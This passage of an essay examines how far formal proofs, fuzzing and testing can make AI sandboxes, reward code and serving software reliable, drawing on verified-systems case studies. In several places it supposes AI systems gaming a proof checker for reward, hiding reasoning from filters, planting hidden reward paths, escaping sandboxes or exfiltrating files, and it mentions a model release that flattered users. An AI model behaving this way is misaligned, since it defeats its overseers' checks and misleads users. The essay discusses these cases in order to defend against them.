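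The comparison for distributed systems is less even. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three proved research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a protocol keeps the copies consistent when messages go missing or arrive late. Such protocols are hard to program. In more than eight months of work, the researchers looked specifically for protocol errors in the prototypes and found none. They found 12 in one year of bug reports for four widely used unproved systems.

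They warn against comparing bug counts directly, since the unproved systems are larger and have far more users. The warning also applies to the protocol errors, though size and popularity seem unlikely to explain all of the difference.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a more direct test in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 to keep its parts separate. A red team, whose job was to attack the system, started with control of one non-critical part and failed to reach the flight controls in the six weeks it had.

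This test was closer to the sandbox problem than Csmith was, because human attackers chose the inputs deliberately. But the engineers had also redesigned the helicopter's software to separate its parts, so the result wasn't due to the proof alone. And six weeks of human effort is weak evidence of what an AI could do by trying thousands of approaches in parallel.

### Errors at the edge of the proof

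Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors, but they did find 16 other bugs in and around the three proved systems. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the code between the proved program and the network, disk and operating system. Nine of these could make servers crash or hang. Several of the 11, including some of those nine, gave wrong results or lost data:

- Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't mark the ones inside a client's data. A client could therefore hide extra commands inside a single request.
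- Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its state, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash in between lost the data.
- Chapar sent updates over a network protocol that can duplicate messages, although its algorithm needed a reliable network. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer value.

One of the 11 bugs crashed a function that Rocq had generated from proved code. The function calls itself once for every update that a lagging server has missed, and each call takes a little memory. It ran out of memory when a server had missed more than 500,000 updates. The proof relied on the false assumption that this memory was unlimited, much like the assumption of unlimited integers in binary search.

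The trusted parts at the edge of these systems came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so developers can test them thoroughly. The researchers built tests for just these parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

A 2026 test found a similar pattern in lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so they would not discourage the tester, then had a Claude agent attack the program with fuzzers. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

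The tester found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and no theorems had been proved about that part. It took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header without checking it. The header of a 156-byte archive could list a size of several billion gigabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.

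The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore allocates only 23 bytes, then lets the program read in far more. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

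The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is limited evidence for the value of proofs. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's design largely prevents even without the theorem about compression. That theorem is about getting the right data back. If the fuzzing runs had been random samples of possible inputs, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 35 million triggers a memory error. They would not rule out a flaw that only one input in 10¹² triggers, which is the kind an attacker looks for.

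seL4 provides a case where a proof's own creators had identified the weak point. In November 2012 a team completed a theorem that seL4 can stop information from passing between programs it is supposed to keep apart. They wrote that the proof might miss a leak through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads and so fails to clear. They gave the example of a faulty transfer to a new processor.

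Within a month after the team wrote this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor they had used for the proof. The processor keeps a record of whether a program has reserved a piece of memory for its exclusive use. The kernel didn't clear this record when it switched programs, so one program could in principle signal to another. The hardware model had left the record out because the kernel never used it. The team then used a more detailed model of the processor to determine by proof whether it had any other such state.

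### Errors in the specification

Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. IronFleet's servers ignore duplicate requests, so that a repeated request to transfer money, for example, is carried out only once. But the specification didn't require this, and the program still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to switch the feature off. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. The other bug was in a test program for Chapar, where a check examined the wrong variable and so always succeeded.

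A specification can easily leave out something obvious. The lean-zip theorem, for example, does not require the program to make files smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip is much better than this, since its developers also proved other properties and the program passed zlib's tests.

Chlipala argues that even a weak specification can rule out the most common security flaws. For example, someone could prove that a program for finding the shortest route through a network returns the shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that it returns a list of places in the network. Each of these theorems rules out buffer overflows, because an overflow could let an attacker make the program do almost anything, including return something that isn't such a list.

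This is a strong argument for proving something about a sandbox even if nobody can fully specify what a sandbox should do. It is less helpful for training code, where many errors have modest effects. For example, a proof that reward code always returns a number between −1 and 1 would rule out memory corruption, but it would not rule out an error that reversed the sign of every reward.

### Errors in the proof tools

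Most people who use proof tools never check the tools' output by hand, so an error in a tool could invalidate many proofs at once. Three of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were of this kind. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading Dafny's output after the line that reported the results, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Together, these two bugs could make the build tool approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The third bug made Dafny report success if a user interrupted it.

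All three tool bugs were in supporting software, not in the part that reasons about proofs. The researchers found no sign that these bugs had hidden wrong code in IronFleet itself.

A more elaborate example appeared in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how a few lines got Lean to accept Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is enormous. Lean has a function that extracts part of a piece of text. If a user requests one byte from a position far beyond the end, the result is empty by the function's mathematical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A user could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the user could prove anything.

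Lean's proof checker was not at fault. The trick needed an optional command, native_decide, which lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. Such a proof relies on the compiler being correct as well as the checker, and Lean lists this extra assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within hours and the mismatch within five days.

One safeguard is to check each proof with several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Slides from Lean (2026) list the standard checker in C++, others in Rust and one in Lean itself. These would not have caught the Fermat trick on their own, because the false claim enters as an assumption and checkers accept assumptions without proof, so someone still has to read the list of assumptions.

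Developers can also test a proof tool by giving it false claims. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, did this with Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisation preserves a program's meaning. They generated pairs of slightly different programs, kept the pairs that gave different results when run, and used Alive2 to check whether the second program was a correct replacement for the first. Alive2 should have rejected every pair. They found hardly any that it didn't reject, but they suspect there could be more among programs with features theirs didn't use.

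These errors would matter more if whoever wrote the proof wanted to deceive the tool. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit a contradiction in text extraction by accident, but an AI rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has a reason to find one. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that people could accept proofs from an AI they don't trust. This is therefore reasonable only with a strict limit on what the proofs may assume.

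### How much confidence do proofs justify?

The table sorts the errors from these cases by cause. It leaves out CompCert's crashes, for which Yang and colleagues give no exact number.

| Case | Wrong specification | False assumption | Unproved code | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
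| lean-zip (kirancodes) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| seL4 (Murray and van Oorschot) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean (Trail of Bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

Nearly two thirds of the 28 errors were in code that nobody had proved correct. This is encouraging, because developers can test that code or extend the proof to it, as CompCert's developer did. But the sample is small, and the low number of wrong specifications may mostly reflect the use of fuzzers, which find crashes well but often miss missing requirements. Compilers and compression programs are also unusually easy to specify.

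In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. It argues that no system is provably safe in the strongest sense, because people can never be certain that the specification captures everything they care about or that the proof has no mistakes. One of its examples is a digital signature scheme from 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later other researchers broke the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

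A proof assistant is designed to catch that kind of error. If a person has a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, a proof of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of being right. With a proof assistant, the same program checks every step, so a long proof is about as reliable as a short one. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2005 message that the essay quotes. The specification can still be wrong.

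MIRI concludes that an advanced AI might work if people prove it correct and definitely won't work if they don't. The cases here support the first half of that claim but not the second, since GCC and LLVM compile most of the world's C programs well enough despite hundreds of bugs. The second half would need a further reason why an advanced AI can tolerate fewer bugs than a compiler, such as an adversary that looks for them. MIRI also didn't expect anyone to prove a whole AI system correct, and suggested that a proof might cover only the top layer that controls the rest.

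Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions is false. Strictly, the theorem then guarantees nothing. In practice, a proved kernel vulnerable to Rowhammer still has no buffer overflows for an attacker to use when memory works normally. They expect that such a proof usually keeps some value, but know of no way to measure it.

They also point out that engineers sometimes change a system just to make a proof possible, and the changes may not stop any real attack. seL4's information-flow theorem requires operators to turn off interrupts, the signals devices use to get the processor's attention. This closes one possible leak but severely restricts many uses, and the theorem no longer applies if an operator turns interrupts back on. The scheduler that seL4's developers added for the same proof might create new timing leaks, which the proof doesn't cover.

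The evidence therefore justifies high confidence that the proved code in a sandbox's small core will do what its theorem requires on ordinary hardware. It justifies much less confidence in the whole sandbox until somebody has also tested the configuration and the code around the core. There is almost no evidence either way on whether such a sandbox would withstand an AI that studies the processor itself for weaknesses. The closest test, on the helicopter, used human attackers and lasted six weeks.

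## Cheaper methods that find or rule out some errors

Engineers can prove the small core of a sandbox correct, but an AI developer's training, grading and serving code is far larger and changes constantly. For code like this, engineers can use methods that take less work than a proof. Some rule out one kind of error throughout a program, while others search for many kinds of error but can't show that none remain.

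### Checking code without running it

A type system labels every value with a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type. For example, if programmers give rewards and losses different types, code that supplies a loss where a reward belongs will not compile. This check covers every line of the program and takes little work once someone has defined the types. It would not catch a reversed sign, because a negated reward still has the type of a reward.

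Memory-safe languages such as Rust also stop a program from reading or writing outside its own areas of memory. Rust's types rule out data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same piece of memory, at least one writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. The main drawback is having to rewrite old code. The guarantees cover only the "safe" part of Rust, and programs that control hardware directly usually need some unsafe code, which is where Mythos Preview found the flaw in a virtual machine monitor.

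Static analysis looks for faults in a program's code without running it. An analyser cannot follow every value a program might compute, so it works with a simplified model of the program and often reports faults that aren't there. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes his experience of this problem with GPUVerify, a tool he and his colleagues built to try to prove that programs for graphics processors have no data races. These programs may run thousands of threads, too many to analyse together. But a race is always between two threads, so GPUVerify examines one arbitrary pair and assumes that the others may have left any values in shared memory. If no such pair can race, the program has no races.

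The assumption about shared memory causes false alarms. Suppose the threads fill a table with numbers that are all different, and each thread then writes to the position given by its number. No two threads can write to the same position, but GPUVerify treats the table's contents as unknown, so it has to allow for two equal numbers and reports a race.

GPUVerify handled most of the programs in public benchmark collections and found several real races. But it had to guess loop invariants, and when its guesses were not good enough, users got a warning that looked just like the warning for a real race. A change that simplified the program could make the analysis much slower, often for no apparent reason. Donaldson concludes that this unpredictability limited the tool more than program size did.

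### Checking a design

Engineers often use model checking to find errors before anyone writes the code. They describe a design as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program called a model checker explores every state the design can reach. If a state violates a requirement, the program prints the steps that led there. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, have worked this way since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). They wrote their designs in TLA+, a specification language that looks more like mathematics than a program.

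A model checker can explore only a limited number of states. If each server in a design can be in any of ten states, five servers have up to 100,000 combined states and 20 servers have up to 10²⁰. Engineers therefore leave out detail or check a small version of the system.

In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai survey the company's methods as of 2025. Many AWS engineers struggled with TLA+, so since 2019 the company has developed P, a language for describing a design as machines that send each other messages. The team behind S3, Amazon's storage service, used P when it changed the service to guarantee that anyone who reads a file right after a change gets the new version. The team's P model exposed several design errors early in development.

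A correct design doesn't help if the code departs from it. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which reads the logs of a running system and checks whether the P design allows the recorded events. This is a runtime check, meaning it examines what a program does as it runs. It works on real traffic, but detects a violation only after it has happened, and only if the logs record the relevant events.

Model checking also misses requirements that nobody stated. Brooker and Desai give the example of a system that stays overloaded after a brief surge because programs whose requests timed out keep retrying. Engineers usually state two kinds of requirement, that nothing bad ever happens and that something good eventually does, and this kind of failure doesn't fit neatly into either category. AWS increasingly uses simulations to look for such failures.

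Bounded checking covers every case up to a fixed size. Donaldson's group and engineers at Google used it on SPIR-V, a standard language for graphics programs. SPIR-V's rules for loops and branches were ambiguous and sometimes contradicted what their designers intended. The group wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, the test suites, an existing checking tool and the engineers' judgement. Every disagreement revealed a mistake in at least one of them. The work led to simpler rules that are now part of the standard.

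All the problems the group found in SPIR-V and in a second language appeared in fairly small examples. After fixing them, the researchers checked considerably larger examples and found no others. This fits the "small scope hypothesis", that most design defects show up in some small case. But the hypothesis isn't safe to assume for code that depends on a numerical limit. A check that stopped at a hundred list entries or video slices would have missed both the overflow in binary search and the FFmpeg flaw.

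### Fuzzing without a right answer

When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether the compiler could be trusted. A student of his adapted Csmith, which generates random C programs, to a language for graphics processors and found more than 50 compiler bugs. The tool produced no false alarms and worked well on large compilers. Donaldson has worked mainly on testing and fuzzing since then, because fuzzing "just works" on software with millions of lines.

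A fuzzer that looks for more than crashes needs some way to recognise a wrong answer. Csmith compares the results from several compilers, but this doesn't work for graphics, where the standards let processors round numbers differently, so there is no single correct image. Donaldson's group solved this with metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs. Their tool, GraphicsFuzz, rewrites a program in ways that should not affect its result, such as adding instructions that never run, and compiles both versions on the same machine. If the two images differ visibly, the compiler has a bug.

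GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the group tested. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Google bought the company that grew out of the project in 2018.

Donaldson concedes that fuzzing gives no guarantees. He adds that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the software already was as on how good the fuzzer is. When a fuzzer finds no bugs, it is therefore hard to tell whether the software is reliable or the fuzzer is weak.

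### How Amazon tests its storage software

In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe applying a combination of these methods to ShardStore, a program of over 40,000 lines that stores customers' data on disks for S3. They did not attempt a full proof, which they considered impractical for a storage system of that size and complexity.

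Their main method was property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property and a tool searches for random inputs that violate it. For each part of ShardStore, the team wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. The model of the index, for example, is an ordinary lookup table in memory, while the real index is a complicated structure on disk. A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading one or restarting the machine. It applies each operation to both programs and compares the results.

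If a test has stored 100 values under random 32-bit keys and then reads a random key, it has about a one in 43 million chance of hitting a stored value. The team therefore biased the random choices toward keys already in use, and toward sizes close to the disk's page size, where bugs are common. When a test fails, the tool removes steps from it as long as it still fails. In one case it shortened a test from 61 operations to six.

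The tests found faults that a person would be unlikely to imagine. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker at the start of each piece of data and a random identifier at both ends. In one scenario, a crash destroyed the last few bytes of a piece, and the next piece was written starting exactly where those bytes had been. If the lost bytes matched the marker, ShardStore later mistook the damaged piece for an intact one and skipped the new piece, which customers' data might depend on. If two bytes are lost, the chance of a match is one in 65,536. The team runs tens of millions of random sequences before each release, so the tests reach even coincidences this rare.

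Timing errors between simultaneous tasks need different tools, because the same input can succeed or fail depending on the order in which the tasks' steps run. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two tasks of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. The team used a tool called Loom to check every interleaving in small pieces of code, and another called Shuttle to check a random sample in larger ones. Loom found a race condition in which one task saved new index data and another cleared that area of the disk before the first had recorded the data's location. Recent entries would have disappeared without an error message.

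The team used bounded checking to prove that no sequence of bytes up to a certain length could crash the code that reads data back from disk, then fuzzed that code with longer sequences. They also ran the tests in an interpreter that detects some of the memory errors possible in unsafe Rust.

These checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers, including two mistakes in the reference models. Two specialists worked on the checks for nine months and a third for three, a total of 21 person-months. The models and checks have about a fifth as many lines as the program, whereas the proofs for fully proved storage systems have three to ten times as many lines as the programs they cover. ShardStore's regular engineers have since taken over most of the work on the checks.

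The team knows of one bug that the tests should have found but didn't. Every test used a very large cache (a store of recently used data), so the code that handles data missing from the cache rarely ran. A human reviewer noticed the bug, and the tests found it once someone made the cache smaller. The team now measures which parts of the code its tests reach.

How a system handles failures also needs deliberate testing, because failures are rare in normal use. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which mishandled minor errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures it examined in distributed systems. Amazon's shopping site ran 733 experiments with artificial faults before its Prime Day sale in 2024. AWS still uses proofs for its most important security boundaries. For example, it proved key properties of the code through which programs inside a Firecracker virtual machine reach its simulated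 hardware. But Anthropic's list of flaws includes a serious one in Firecracker, so the proved properties presumably don't cover everything an attacker could use.

### Testing against a small proved model

A reference model can contain mistakes, as two of ShardStore's did. A team can reduce this danger by proving properties of the model and then testing the production code against it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for Cedar, a language developers use to write rules about who may do what in an application. A request succeeds if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

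The team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The program that customers use is written in Rust, and nobody has proved it correct. A fuzzer generates rules, data and requests, sends them to both the model and the Rust program, and reports any difference. Each test runs for six hours a day, usually long enough to try millions of inputs. The model makes a typical decision in six microseconds, faster than the Rust program, so it doesn't slow the tests down.

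Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while building the model and proving things about it, and 21 more by testing. They found ten of the 21 by comparing the Rust program with the model. They found the other 11 by testing properties that need no second program, such as whether a rule stays the same when it is printed and read back in. Eight of those 11 were in the code for reading and formatting rules, which the Lean model doesn't include.

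AWS went further with the engine that decides whether requests to its own services are allowed. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes a four-year project to replace the old engine with one proved correct in Dafny. This was difficult because the old engine itself was the only complete description of the right behaviour. Random tests that compared the two engines exposed 13 differences in an early version of the specification. The team then ran both engines side by side on real requests and found seven more differences, all caused by gaps or mistakes in the specification rather than by the proofs or the proof tools.

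The table compares the three projects.

| | ShardStore | Cedar | AWS authorization engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of production code | 44,048 | 15,693 | 3,303 |
| Lines of model or specification | 450 | 1,673 | 11,570, including proofs |
| Lines of proof | None | 5,714 | Included above |
| Is the production code proved? | No | No | Yes, before translation into Java |
| Problems found | 16 | 25 | 20, in the specification |

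Only two of the 28 errors in the earlier table of failures in proved software were in specifications. Chakarov and colleagues found 20 specification errors in a single project, which suggests that such errors are more common than the table implies.

The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real requests. If these were a random sample of future requests, the team could be 95% confident that the engines differ on fewer than three in 10¹⁵. The engine handles a billion requests a second, so that rate would still allow one difference about every four days.

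Proofs also took ongoing work that tests do not. Dafny's automated prover is sensitive to small changes, so most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, even if they were unrelated to it. This delayed releases by up to 14 days until the team reorganised its most fragile proofs.

### One property checked in four ways

The errors that exposed Claude's chain of thought to its reward code show what the different methods would add for an AI developer. Let x be a task, c the model's reasoning, y its answer and R the reward. The requirement is that

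R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y) for every x and y and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′.

In words, if someone changes only the reasoning, the reward must stay the same.

The method that takes the least work is to read a random sample of the reward code's inputs and look for reasoning that should not be there. If a share p of the inputs contain such reasoning, the chance that a sample of n inputs includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

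| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

An audit of 100 samples would almost certainly have caught the larger error, which affected about 8% of samples, and would probably have missed the earlier one, which affected under 0.01%. Reading 30,000 samples to look for the earlier error would take a person 500 hours at a minute each. But that error was concentrated near the end of training. If all of it fell in the last 1%, about 1% of the samples there would be affected, and reading 299 of them would be enough. The person reading them also has to know what to look for. Redwood Research suggests that poor communication inside Anthropic may have been part of the problem.

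A computer can check far more samples by altering the reasoning and scoring the answer again. This is metamorphic testing, as in GraphicsFuzz, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct reward, only that the two rewards should be equal. If the grader's scores vary at random, the test needs more repetitions. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and altering the reasoning lowers them by 0.02 on average. One pair of scores is too noisy to show this, but over 450 pairs the average difference is three times its standard error, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

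The choice of alteration matters as much as the number of tests, because a grader's score may stay the same under most changes and shift only when the reasoning states a plan to cheat. Some of the altered versions should therefore contain such a plan. Rescoring also shows whether the reasoning affected the reward, whereas an audit can show only that the reward code received it. Rescoring could therefore have tested the objection that the exposure had no effect because the graders scored only whether tasks were completed.

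Neither method prevents future errors. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic build training environments in parallel, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for making sure that no group made it. A shared interface would address this by requiring every environment to call a scoring function that accepts only a task and an answer, not the reasoning. With suitable types, code that passed in the whole transcript would not compile.

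This removes the direct path from reasoning to reward but leaves some indirect ones. The code that separates the reasoning from the answer might cut in the wrong place, so part of the reasoning ends up in the answer. The scoring function might also read a log file that contains the full transcript.

An information-flow proof would cover these paths too, as long as the code they run through is part of the proof's model. It marks the reasoning as restricted and shows that nothing restricted can influence the reward. It also catches indirect influence, which a search for reward formulas that include the reasoning would miss. Suppose the code gives a reward of zero if the reasoning contains the word "cheat", and otherwise grades the answer. Neither formula includes the reasoning, but the reasoning determines which one is used, so the proof would fail. If a neural network grades the answers, the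 proof only has to show that the network gets the same input, including any random numbers, whatever the reasoning was. It doesn't need to analyse the network's weights.

Such a proof would still assume that someone had correctly specified where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. It could also miss leaks outside its model, as seL4's information-flow theorem did not cover a leak through a part of the processor that its model left out. For an accidental error in reward code, the first three methods together would probably catch nearly everything that the proof would. The proof becomes more valuable if an AI writes the environments and might hide a path on purpose, since random tests are unlikely to find a path that opens only on a rare input.

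Redwood Research thinks a process for catching faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. This is an outsider's guess, and Redwood calls it wild speculation. But it is plausible compared with the 21 person-months for ShardStore, where the team checked many properties of a complicated program rather than just one.

### Do formal methods help most at the design stage?

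Some people think formal methods help most before any code is written, because they force people to state exactly what they want. One independent AI safety researcher argued in an online discussion that formal methods work well for specifying and designing safety mechanisms, but poorly for checking millions of lines of code written by trial and error. The same researcher recalled a seller of formal methods tools saying that the tools make only the best tenth of programmers more productive.

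The requirement to "keep the chain of thought out of the reward" gives some support to this view, because the formula exposes an ambiguity that is easy to miss in the English sentence. Suppose a filter discards episodes with suspicious reasoning before training. The formula still holds, since the reward for each episode is unaffected, but the filter would teach the model to hide its reasoning much as penalizing that reasoning would. Anyone who notices this has to decide whether to forbid such filters as well.

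Industrial projects provide similar evidence. The SPIR-V project improved a language standard without proving any program correct. When Lean required Cedar's developers to prove that one of their definitions would stop, they discovered that it could run forever, and they doubt that tests would easily have found this. Brooker and Desai report that formal models of the Aurora database helped engineers cut a distributed commit, the step that makes a change final, from two network round trips to one and a half. They credit such improvements partly to the careful thinking that writing a formal description requires.

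But these examples don't establish that formal methods help most at the design stage. Cedar's developers found four bugs through modelling and proof and 21 through testing, and most of ShardStore's 16 problems were in the code. Bug counts may understate the value of finding a design error early, since such errors can be expensive to correct later. The accounts also come from people who chose these methods, and none compares similar teams with and without a formal specification.

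For AI developers, the benefit of having to write a precise requirement depends on whether they were unclear about what they wanted. Anthropic seems to have exposed Opus 4's reasoning because its priorities were unclear, and having to write a precise requirement might well have prevented that. It would not have prevented the two later errors, which broke a rule the company had already adopted. OpenAI likewise had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Both companies lacked a test for their rule, and Brooker and Desai suggest that the most important use of formal specifications at AWS may be to supply the right answers for tests.

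## Whether the properties that matter can be written down

Tests and proofs both need a statement of the right behaviour, and some kinds are much easier to state than others. The table lists five properties an AI developer might want to guarantee, starting with the one people can state most precisely.

| Property | What a precise statement needs | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No memory access out of bounds | One rule: a program may use position i of a list of n items only if 0 ≤ i < n | Almost nothing |
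| Isolation between users | A definition of everything one user can observe | Whether response times count, for example |
| Exact serving: users get the output of the function that the weights define | The formulas of the model's architecture, and the weights | How to treat rounding |
| A sandbox that permits only listed actions | A list, with a definition of each action | Which actions belong on the list |
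| An AI that does not harm people | A model of how actions affect people, and a definition of harm | Nearly everything |

The rule about memory is the same for every program, so a compiler can enforce it without knowing what the program is for.

Isolation depends more on the program. Let a be what Alice sends to a server, b what Bob sends, and view(a, b) everything Alice can observe. Isolation requires that view(a, b) = view(a, b′) for any b and b′, which has the same form as the requirement that rewards not depend on the chain of thought. The hard part is defining the view. Suppose the server saves time when a request begins with text it has recently processed. If Alice's answer arrives in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.8, she learns that somebody has just sent the same text. If the view contains only the words of her answer, the requirement doesn't rule out this leak. Adding the delay to the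 view rules it out, but then the server can no longer save time by reusing one user's processing for another.

A sandbox rule can be exact and still permit harm. If a sandbox's list of permitted actions includes reading customer files and sending email, the AI can email the files to a stranger. The rule's author can forbid that combination, but has to think of it first.

A clear statement can also be very hard to prove. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The statement "This program never performs the forbidden action" is precise, but it is true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742.

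### A specification for serving a model

Donaldson and his collaborators hope to prove exact serving in Keystone, a new project at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The project's money comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, calculates the next token from the preceding ones with a fixed series of mathematical operations. Call this function f_W, where W stands for the weights. Let x be one user's tokens, and let B be all the other requests on the same machine. The requirement is

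serve(W, x, B) = f_W(x) for every W, x and B.

If the software picks the next token at random, the random number becomes another input on both sides. A plain program for f_W takes only a few hundred lines. Serving software is much longer because it has to be fast, and Donaldson names three of the techniques it uses:

- Paged attention stores the intermediate results for a request in small blocks scattered across memory, with a table for finding them again.
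- Prefix caching reuses intermediate results when several requests begin with the same text.
- Continuous batching adds new requests to a group that is already in progress.

None of these should change an answer, but one wrong entry in the table of blocks could make the model continue Alice's conversation from Bob's data. The theorem rules this out because B does not appear on the right-hand side, so Alice's answer cannot depend on Bob's request. The theorem does not cover how long Alice waits for her answer.

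The theorem would have been relevant to some of Anthropic's serving errors. When the software dropped the most likely token, users got something other than f_W(x). A proof could have exposed this error only if it covered the faulty routine for finding likely tokens, rather than assuming the routine was correct. The theorem would not have ruled out the error that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, because the server could have computed f_W(x) perfectly while another program kept removing that reasoning from x.

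This specification is unusually clear because it takes the weights as given. The version of GPT-4o that flattered people also had a well-defined f_W, and a server that met the specification perfectly would have reproduced the flattery exactly. Specifying how the weights should behave would require another function, g, that gives the right answer to every prompt. It is easy to write g for multiplication problems, but nobody can write it for questions like "Should I leave my job?" If people could write g for everything, they would have little need to train a model.

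Some properties of a network can be written down without g. For example, engineers may want to prove that an image classifier gives the same label if no pixel changes by more than 1%. One method tracks the range of values each part of the network can take. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the network then subtracts a from 2a, the method gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8, which is three times as wide as the true range of 0.4 to 0.6. If this happened at each of 20 layers, the final range would be about 3.5 billion times as wide as the true one. More careful methods give narrower ranges but need more computation.

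Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, reported that formal methods were becoming applicable even to some networks with more than 100 million weights. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for such tools. Omohundro disagrees with most of the talk but accepts that applying formal methods to transformers this way probably isn't practical.

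Even a perfect proof that serving software is correct doesn't show customers that a provider is running that software. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points out that a dishonest provider could charge for one model while running a cheaper, weaker one. In principle, a provider could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, but the paper describes the usual techniques as infeasible for large models. It proposes lower-overhead checks for providers that already use methods to keep the user's text private.

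### Rounding

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

The order of additions matters, and fast serving software may change that order depending on how many requests it is handling. The same prompt can then give slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

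If f_W is a function on exact real numbers, no practical server meets the requirement. Hatfield-Dodds warns that conclusions based on treating floating-point numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant. The warning is right about the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in Anthropic's serving code, because that mismatch doesn't exist in a model with exact numbers. It is too strong for errors in the table of blocks, which don't involve rounding.

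A specification could treat rounding in at least four ways.

| Requirement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The result is within a fixed distance of the exact one | Allows any order of operations | The distance one can prove may be uselessly large |
| The server performs the same rounded operations in one fixed order | Determines every digit | Forbids many ways of saving time |
| The server may use any order from a permitted set | Allows more ways of saving time | Other users' requests may slightly affect an answer |
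| The right numbers reach the right operations, whatever those operations compute | Covers paging, caching and batching | Misses errors in the arithmetic itself |

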